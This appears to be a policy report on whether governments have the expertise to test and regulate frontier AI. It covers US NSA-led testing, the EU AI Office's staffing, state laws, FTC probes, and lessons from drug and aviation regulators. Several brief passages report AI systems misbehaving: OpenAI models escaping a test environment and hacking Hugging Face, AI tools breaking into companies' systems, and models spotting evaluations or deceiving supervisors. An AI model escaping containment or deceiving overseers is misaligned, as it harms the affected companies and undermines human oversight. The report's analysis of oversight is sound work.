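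NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Trump's order rejects mandatory review but creates what such a review would most need, a government test for when a model has become dangerous. It considers this a sturdier basis for oversight than President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training computation is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a developer that finds a more efficient method can build a more dangerous model below the threshold. A good test that measures ability directly avoids that problem.

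### Who checks the NSA?

Outsiders would find it hard to learn whether this test is good. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake.

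The order's wording is looser than this suggests. Three departments develop the benchmark together, and the NSA director decides on "the threshold". The order says only that developers may engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether their particular models qualify. In practice Liu is probably right, since no other official has a named role in the decision and the NSA has the most expertise in hacking. But the White House could assign the job of judging particular models to someone else without rewriting the order, and CAISSI would be an obvious candidate.

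Liu proposes instead that the Pentagon appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the government's evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners. These criteria matter commercially as well as for safety, because a bank or software company with early access to a powerful model gains an advantage over its competitors.

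The research centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which funds them and includes the NSA. Liu concedes that adding another assessor would take time, and a few days matter in a 30-day window. The centres could avoid most of that delay by examining the benchmark in advance and then reviewing a sample of past decisions, instead of taking part in every one. They could still catch technical errors this way, but they would be less useful against political pressure because their reports would go to the same officials.

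### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished its testing framework at the beginning of August. The news came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported it in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, but could not learn from the White House which metrics the tests would use or how the government would report the results. A day later, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies.

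The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over the key documents. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question was pressing in London, where AISI had just lost and regained access to American models.

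Some of this secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on published test questions, and a detailed account of what a model can hack would help attackers. The government could avoid both risks and still publish the list of participating companies, the length of a typical review, the number of models tested and what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

### Losing and replacing technologists

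The centre's trouble was part of a wider loss of technical staff. Early in 2025 the administration turned the US Digital Service, which sent technologists to help struggling agencies, into the base of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and 21 of its staff resigned together in February. In March the administration closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies. Almost everyone at the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon team that had fought to hire Jack Cable, resigned that spring. Most of these people did not test frontier models, but they knew how to get technologists into government despite the civil service's hiring habits. A testing body needs that skill as soon as it has money to spend.

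The main replacement so far is the US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office started in December 2025 to recruit about a thousand technologists for terms of around two years. Many of them are to be early in their careers. Executive Order 14409 directed the office to expand the programme's routes for cybersecurity specialists. This could help agencies patch their systems, but it is less likely to bring in people who can design tests that a frontier model can't detect as tests, because few people have that skill and they are seldom early in their careers.

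A House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would do more. It would put the centre into law, so that a president could no longer abolish it by reorganising a department. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, slightly more than AISI gets. He then withdrew it, along with another that would have lifted a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He said the right amount would be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

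The committee's approval has not yet changed anything at the centre. In November it still had $10 million a year, and its new name was not the one in the bill, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill still needs the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president. Even then, it would only authorise funding up to a limit, and a separate spending bill would have to provide the money. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal status with the pre-emption of many state AI laws. Combining the two could help the popular measure on the centre pass as part of a bigger bill, or could cause it to fail because pre-emption is much more divisive.

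NIST has meanwhile found ways to build tests without waiting for Congress. In July it introduced an AI Technology Evaluation platform, which grades models in selected areas using data not available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The centre also works with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI models. They announced the partnership in February 2025. Its first product, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026 (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

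DualChem has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a substance, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Older tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent right. More worryingly, even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway, and it was no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A government needs to know this to set rules for safeguards, and could not have learned it from the NSA's hacking benchmark.

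The partnership also has weaknesses. Its first benchmark took 20 months, during which developers released several generations of models. Scale says it could repeat the work in any field the government cares about, which may be true, but Scale has a commercial interest in saying so. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025. That did not necessarily affect a chemistry test. Still, if companies write more of the government's tests, the government will need enough experts of its own to notice when a test is too lenient.

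### Did the capacity erode or move?

Several facts suggest that this capacity has eroded. Three heads of the centre have left since the start of 2025, its budget is tiny, and it has stopped publishing. It had no named role in the order or in Gold Eagle. In September Trump asked the companies for a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

The other reading starts from the centre's limits. It had no power to stop a release, no money for very expensive tests, and limited access to secret intelligence. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking and works with classified information every day. In early May, before the order, the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).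 Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience offers some support for this, since AISI has gained a good deal from its closeness to three prime ministers, but AISI also kept publishing, including about its own mistakes.

Other evidence would be more useful than the centre's silence, because a security agency doing excellent work would be silent too.

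| Evidence | If capacity eroded | If capacity moved |
|---|---|---|
| Where the experts went | To companies, with nobody hired in their place | To the NSA or the White House, or equally good people now work there |
| Money | The centre stays near $10 million and no other agency gets funds for testing | The 2027 budget pays for testing, at the centre or elsewhere |
| Depth of the tests | A few days per model, little computing power, hacking only | Weeks per model, with safeguards off, and work on biology, chemistry and models' behaviour |
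| Response to a bad result | Officials ignore it, or act only against companies out of favour | Officials restrict any company's model on evidence that a cleared outsider can check |

Congress could get most of this information without it being declassified, because its intelligence committees and auditors can inspect secret programmes. The quickest check would probably be to compare the number of machine-learning researchers at the NSA and the centre now with the number in January 2025, because they can't build good tests without such researchers, even if they have money and authority.

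Based on what is public so far, the change seems to differ by risk. For hacking, authority has clearly moved to the security agencies, and capacity may well have moved with it. For chemical and biological weapons, and for models that deceive or disobey, the order gives no other agency the job of testing, so the small centre at NIST remains the main place for that testing. If the centre lost staff or independence, testing for these risks would be weaker, even if the NSA has gained capacity.

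## Can governments hire and act fast enough to enforce AI laws?

The British and American testing bodies depend on companies' consent, but the European Union has given its AI Office, part of the European Commission, legal powers that they lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. On that day the two teams closest to this work had 72 people between them. California has had a law on frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both states rely on offices that mostly do other work to carry out these laws.

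A regulator can send its first questions within weeks of getting a new power, as the AI Office did. Recruiting people who can judge the answers takes much longer, and the models change in the meantime.

### The EU AI Office

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists four articles of the AI Act that give the office its main powers. Article 91 covers documents and information, Article 92 covers evaluations and access to models, and Article 93 covers orders to fix a problem or take a model off the market. Article 101 covers fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 percent would be €1.5 billion, more than 30 times the €46.5 million in funding for the office reported in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

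The best count of staff at the European Commission's AI Office comes from a Commission official who spoke to Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). By all three counts, about 40 people, not all of them technical, have to assess the riskiest models of every developer that sells in Europe.

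The EU's AI Office took two years to reach the size planned for its first day. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission wanted about 100 staff, including 20 transferred from other departments, but had no extra money for them in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. By May 2024 the plan had grown to more than 140 people when the office opened in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About half a year before the rules for advanced models began to apply in August 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on carrying out the AI Act. Transformer put the total above 125 in autumn 2025, with 35 more due by the end of the year. That would have brought it to more than 160, but the office still had only 145 in July 2026.

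*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies for the European Commission. But Soares reports that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. In July the European Commission (2026) was still inviting applications for about 40 contract jobs, probably the same ones. It expected to fill them over the course of 2027 but reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. The application deadline in its *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026) was 8 September, five weeks after the enforcement powers began.

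If all 38 arrive and join the compliance and safety teams, those teams will have 110 people. Voss wanted more than 200 working on the rules. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Nobody can calculate the right number precisely, because it depends on how many developers need close attention. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible for 2027 whatever happens to the budget.

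Meanwhile, an amendment to the AI Act has given the office more work. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers, and made the office solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). ChatGPT is one such system. National authorities supervise most other systems, but many of these authorities are not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for the AI Act, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao.

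The office did use its new powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have their paperwork in order, after a year in which its approach was "very cooperative". His firm represents developers, so he is well placed to notice the change. Sending questions takes a small office little work because the companies write the answers, but the office's experts will then have to read those answers and decide which to doubt.

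More staff would not solve every problem, because even an office of 200 would face gaps in its legal authority. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The incident also fell into a legal grey area, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

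### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By November 2026, the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

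It is unclear how many people in either state government can read a technical safety report critically, or how much money the states have for this work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports securely and use them, and gives this as a reason for states to require publication instead. Academics, journalists and campaigners can then read a company's framework and complain if it is missing or vague. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, by contrast, calls for both a framework and a detailed report on each risky model, and the report sometimes goes only to the AI Office.

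Publication saves a state some work, but mainly on the easier tasks. Outsiders can see that a company promised to test each model for hacking ability before release, but they usually can't see whether the tests were thorough or whether managers ignored the result. An attorney general would need internal records, and someone who understands them, to prove that a company broke its own framework. Employees could help, but Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's special protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

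Reporting costs companies very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The government later abandoned the proposal. Most of the expense of such a rule falls on the government, which has to employ people who know what to look for in the emails.

### The Federal Trade Commission's old powers

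In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) started enforcement without any AI law, using the power over unfair or deceptive business practices that Congress gave it in 1938. In mid-October it confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

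Using existing law saved the FTC years. It already had investigators, lawyers and the right to compel answers, whereas the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine a model developer until 2026. But consumer protection law is poorly suited to dangerous models. The FTC looks for companies that misled consumers or harmed them unfairly, and a developer that described a dangerous model honestly would not have misled anyone. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, though it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. An inquiry can still change behaviour before any order exists, and Anthropic has said that this one could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

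| Enforcer | Staff for this work | Largest penalty | Powers began | First steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 38 in AI safety, 34 in compliance | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026 | Information requests, 24 August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | Unclear | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Unclear |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Unclear | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 | Registration of developers |
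| FTC | Existing investigators and lawyers | Usually none for a first violation | 1938 | Subpoenas and demands for testimony, 2026 |

### Twenty-four countries compared

Many other countries have also done more to make rules than to check compliance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. About two thirds of the countries had what the assessment calls "relatively stable arrangements" for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. Fewer than 40 percent had them for adversarial testing and audits, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents. Five of the 24 had them for controlling how companies deploy risky systems.

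The researchers broke readiness down into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and answered them from public documents. They used the answers to place every country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. Countries in the top two tiers count as having stable arrangements. For most questions they looked at the position on 31 August 2026, but for actions such as investigations and exercises they went back to January 2024. They did not combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking for each country.

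This method rewards paperwork. The 130 facts include whether a country has a dedicated budget for AI governance but not how many people it has who can test a model, so an institute with five researchers scores much like one with a hundred. The researchers also rely on what governments publish and record a "no" when they find no evidence, so the testing that the US National Security Agency does in secret would earn no credit. And they credit EU law to France, Germany and Italy, although a single understaffed office in Brussels enforces much of it for all three.

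The researchers also chose countries partly because public information about them was available, so the sample probably looks better prepared than the world as a whole. Only three of the 24 countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, represent the lower-income groups. Two of the project's three leaders work at Chinese institutions, and China is among the countries assessed. The project had help from Chinese AI companies, but also from outside groups such as SaferAI, and it doesn't rank countries, which removes the most obvious opportunity for bias. The gap between rules and checks is wide enough to remain despite most of these problems, since a method that favours documents should make governments that write rules but don't enforce them look better than they are.

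### Why hiring takes so long

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Recent AI Office vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Low taxes on EU salaries narrow the gap a little. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, says the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. Britain's AISI can pay more, at £145,000, and Transformer found that at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

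Some candidates who would accept the pay drop out during the hiring process. Candidates for a specialist post register in a database and wait to learn whether they are among the "best matches", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* explains. They may then have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test before an interview. The process takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and helps to fund Transformer's publisher. Senior posts can take longer still. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About 19 months later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

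EU institutions also have fewer people to hire from than companies do. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most of the researchers in London and San Francisco, and Transformer reports pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any firm rule requires this balance and suspects an implicit political wish. But the European Commission's (2026) vacancy notice for a legal officer at the AI Office refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so the wish is at least partly official. The Commission regulates for 27 countries and has good reasons to employ people from all of them, but balancing nationalities makes it harder to hire AI specialists, of whom Europe has so few, than lawyers or economists.

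Contract staff can generally stay for no more than six years at any EU institution, so the office gains less from training them. Work with secret intelligence also requires a security clearance, which has caused delays at AISI.

American job classifications also make it hard to recognise qualified applicants. When Jack Cable applied for a Pentagon job that called for experience with "computer-project assignments", the human-resources officer could not connect that phrase with the programming tools Cable had listed. A government hiring someone to test whether AI agents deceive their supervisors would have the same trouble, because no standard job description covers that work and few human-resources officers could recognise a good candidate.

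### How guidance hardens

Pahlka calls the general process behind Cable's rejection the "cascade of rigidity". It starts with a reasonable law and needs no bad intentions along the way:

1. Legislators set an aim and leave room for judgment, as in the information security law with its long list of measures to choose from.
2. Each level of government writes guidance for the level below it. The White House instructs departments, which instruct agencies, which instruct bureaus and divisions. At every stage the text becomes more specific and more prescriptive.
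3. A team proposes to use its judgment, but a single refusal from any manager above it is enough to stop the plan.
4. Compliance officers expect blame for an omission but none for a delay, so they ask for everything on the list.
5. The team does everything on the list and has less time for the original aim, such as testing whether the software is secure. Eventually officials mistake the habit for the law, as many have done with the assessment of job applicants by experts.

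Rules also interfere with each other. In 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to plan for racial equity, and a later study found that 21 of 25 agencies had serious trouble getting the data they needed. Pahlka blames this largely on earlier laws that protect privacy and limit the number of forms the public must fill in. Guidance sometimes also gets distorted as it is passed down. After the first federal guidance on AI appeared, an official responsible for health data told researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out most data analysis.

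Pahlka writes about the government's own use of AI, not its regulation of AI companies. Her argument about hiring applies directly to regulators, because they recruit under the same rules as other agencies. Applying the rest of her argument requires some inference. An inspector who can't judge whether a company's safety test was well designed can still check that the company's report has a section on safety tests. If enough inspectors do this, companies will learn to write that section well, whether or not the tests are well designed. The EU's code of practice gives companies a good deal of discretion over how they manage risks, but an office short of experts could end up enforcing it as a checklist without anyone deciding to.

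Her evidence is a set of vivid cases, mostly from people who lived through them, and it does not show how often the cascade happens. The rigid rules also have a purpose. Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883 to stop politicians from giving government jobs to their supporters. More discretion in hiring would have helped Cable, but discretion also let the Trump administration drop Collin Burns, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. Letting experts choose experts avoids much of this conflict because colleagues in the field judge the candidates rather than political appointees.

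### The pacing problem in numbers

Winter and Bullock argue that the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law, is worse for AI because even the people who build a model may not know at first what it can do. Institutions also tend to underestimate exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued at roughly 25 percent a year.

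METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of roughly 2^(*t*/3.6) during a government process that lasts *t* months. The table applies this formula to METR's latest figure of 27 hours.

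| Process | Doublings | Growth in task length | 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month hiring round | 3.3 | About 10-fold | 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks |
| 18-month rulemaking | 5 | 32-fold | 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work |
| Four-year rulemaking, the US average | 13.3 | About 10,000-fold | Well over a century of full-time work |

The four-year figure is a reason to distrust the extrapolation. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and nobody could build a test with tasks that take a person a century. But the rate still matters a great deal over the time an office takes to fill its vacancies or write a rule. The CNAS report's figures for GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025 imply that the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months. At that pace, it would grow fourfold during a 12-month hiring round and eightfold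 during an 18-month rulemaking.

A tenfold increase in task length does not mean a tenfold increase in danger. METR does not measure harm, and it mostly uses software tasks, which give little direct evidence of whether a model can help someone make a poison. The harm a model causes also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards hold, and whether defenders have comparably good tools. Risk may also rise in jumps, as the arithmetic of AISI's 32-step attack suggests.

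The measure does imply that anything a government bases on the abilities of current models will soon be out of date. Tests become too easy, a job description written in July may miss the skills the office needs a year later, and thresholds stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Rules that don't depend on what models can do stay useful much longer. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours, for example, will make as much sense for the models of 2028 as it does now. Governments can take their time writing such rules, as long as they have people ready to read the reports.

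### Testing the remedies

Special pay is probably the easiest remedy to afford. Raising the salaries of 40 people in the AI Office's safety team by $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year. The raises would not match the companies' offers, but AISI recruits well without matching them. Baneth says the obstacle is the EU's rigid pay scales, which leave little room to attract people from the private sector. The problem is more political than financial, because changing the scales for one small team would cause resentment among other staff.

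Improving selection is even easier. Pahlka reports that the US Digital Service and the federal personnel office got better hires and more satisfied managers when they let subject experts assess candidates. Under President Biden, the personnel office also gave agencies "direct hire authority" for AI jobs, which removes some of the usual hiring steps. Neither measure needed a new law. But faster hiring did not protect technologists in the US government from the staff cuts of 2025, and an agency that drives out the people it recruits will find it harder to recruit again.

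Secondments, in which a company, university or laboratory lends a government someone for a year or two, suit a field where knowledge quickly goes out of date. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so someone who has just been working on frontier AI may be more useful than a civil servant who left the field in 2024. But a secondee from a developer can't credibly investigate that developer, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Secondees from universities avoid most of this conflict but know less about how the companies train their models. Either kind of secondee may leave before an investigation ends, so an office also needs permanent staff who remember what the company has already told it.

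A reserve corps would consist of outside experts whom a government has cleared and contracted in advance and can call on in an emergency. The AI Office has a similar group, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel has more members than the safety team has staff, and they know about auditing and engineering as well as AI research. But they only advise, and most of them presumably have other jobs. A reserve can help with a sudden crisis or an unusually hard question, but it cannot read documents from every developer week after week. It is also useless if nobody calls it, as happened with Australia's AI Safety Institute during the Medicare breach.

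Winter and Bullock recommend that legislatures let regulators define which models a law covers, so that the definition can change without a new law. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models at the time, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and the later training that turned the base model into R1, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Even so, the threshold would have needed revision within months.

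The AI Act has a milder version of the same defect. The AI Office has wide discretion to decide which models pose systemic risk, but it can't change the fact that the Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them. Companies are often unsure whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties. Winter and Bullock accept that flexible definitions have drawbacks, since businesses want predictable rules and officials are less accountable than legislators. Flexible definitions may also be slow to update. If an American agency needs four years to make an ordinary rule, it may not be able to change a definition much faster than the legislature could pass a new law. To act quickly, the agency would also need the legislature to give it a short procedure, and enough technical staff to notice when the definition had failed.

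Scarce experts would go further if countries pooled them. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The AI Office is the most advanced example of pooling, and its record is mixed. Forty specialists in Brussels can do more than one or two in each of 27 capitals, especially since most member states were late even in naming a contact point. But the office also inherited a citizenship rule, a fixed pay scale and pressure to balance nationalities.

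A worldwide body would face all of that on a larger scale, and it would need access to models made mostly in the United States, whose government opposes international regulation. Virkkunen has said the EU will keep pushing for an agreement anyway. China is building a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Qiao and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Joint testing between willing institutes is more modest and already happens. Participating countries can share methods and divide the work, but each still needs some experts of its own to understand the results, and fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries in the readiness assessment had stable arrangements for sharing information about AI risks across borders.

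## How have regulators of other technologies gained and lost expertise?

Drug makers, aircraft builders and banks have also known more about their products than the officials overseeing them. Their regulators have existed long enough to show how a government acquires experts and how it can lose the benefit of their judgment while keeping its legal powers. The US Congress is a simpler case, because it had an office of technical experts and closed it.

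### Drugs: chemists before powers

American drug regulation began with experts who had little authority. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), act against impure or mislabelled products, but it did not require companies to test new drugs before selling them. According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018), Harvey Wiley, the bureau's chief, expected chemists to be the heroes of the new system by finding violations in the laboratory and explaining them to the offenders, who would then mend their ways.

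By 1933 the FDA wanted a new law, and its staff toured the country with an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". The bill spent five years in Congress. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that most of the arguments were over by 1937, but Congress had stalled. That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because its label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, though it contained none. Inspectors then tracked down almost all of the remaining supply through salesmen, pharmacies and patients.

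President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Historians at the FDA say the public outcry reshaped the bill's drug provisions and got it passed. Companies now had to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the agency changed from a police force that confiscated bad drugs into a body that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

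In 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the 1938 law, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept sending the application back, although the company pressed her to approve it. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 cases are known in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. Kelsey was a physician and a pharmacologist, and as a student in 1937 she had worked in the Chicago laboratory that studied the sulfanilamide elixir for the FDA. A less qualified reviewer with the same legal power could easily have let the 60 days run out.

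Congress strengthened the law in 1962, requiring companies to show that a drug worked and ending automatic approval. Legislators again had a head start, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices. Scholars commonly claim that new regulatory laws follow crises, as Carpenter and Sin (2007) point out in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. Daniel Carpenter's later history of the FDA gives officials a more active part. A review for the libertarian Reason Foundation describes it as a careful record of how officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence.

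The FDA needed staff for its new duties, and by the late 1980s a typical review took more than two years. Since 1992 companies have paid a fee with each application, and in return the FDA has promised to meet deadlines. The fees now cover well over half the cost of its work on human drugs. The government's auditors reported in 2002 that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that the median time to approve a standard drug had fallen from about 27 months to 14. But they also found that the FDA had cut staff for other work to meet spending conditions attached to the fees.

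The evidence on safety is less clear. The auditors found that companies had withdrawn a higher share of drugs for safety reasons since the fees began, but the size of the increase depended on which years they compared. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, the deadlines caused these problems and would have done so regardless of who paid the reviewers. A government could charge AI developers for testing without promising to finish by a set date, although the developers would probably ask for one.

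### Aviation: 45 officials and 1,500 company representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every American aircraft design, but for more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' own engineers do part of the checking. The most detailed account of how this went wrong is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

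Until 2005 the FAA appointed the engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. That year it began to authorise whole companies, which chose and managed their own representatives. At Boeing, managers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's experts, who were spared many routine questions but also heard about fewer problems. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. In 2016, 39 percent of the Boeing representatives who answered a company survey perceived potential "undue pressure".

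The 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong readings. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 tasks in approving the aircraft to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work came to include safety documents on MCAS that the agency had at first kept for itself. The FAA's Boeing office had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 company representatives, or more than 60 per engineer. Only six of the engineers were senior.

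The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of regulators from nine foreign authorities and experts from the FAA and NASA. The team found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that those it had showed "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, a piece of flight control software, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) said more bluntly that the agency lacked the expertise to understand the system. Lack of awareness and lack of expertise are different failings, since even an excellent engineer can be unaware of something the company hasn't explained. In 2013 a Boeing representative had approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because the company worried about the consequences of emphasising a new function. The software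 later became much more aggressive.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both the agency and Boeing had followed the established process. The international team also warned that as systems become more complex, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

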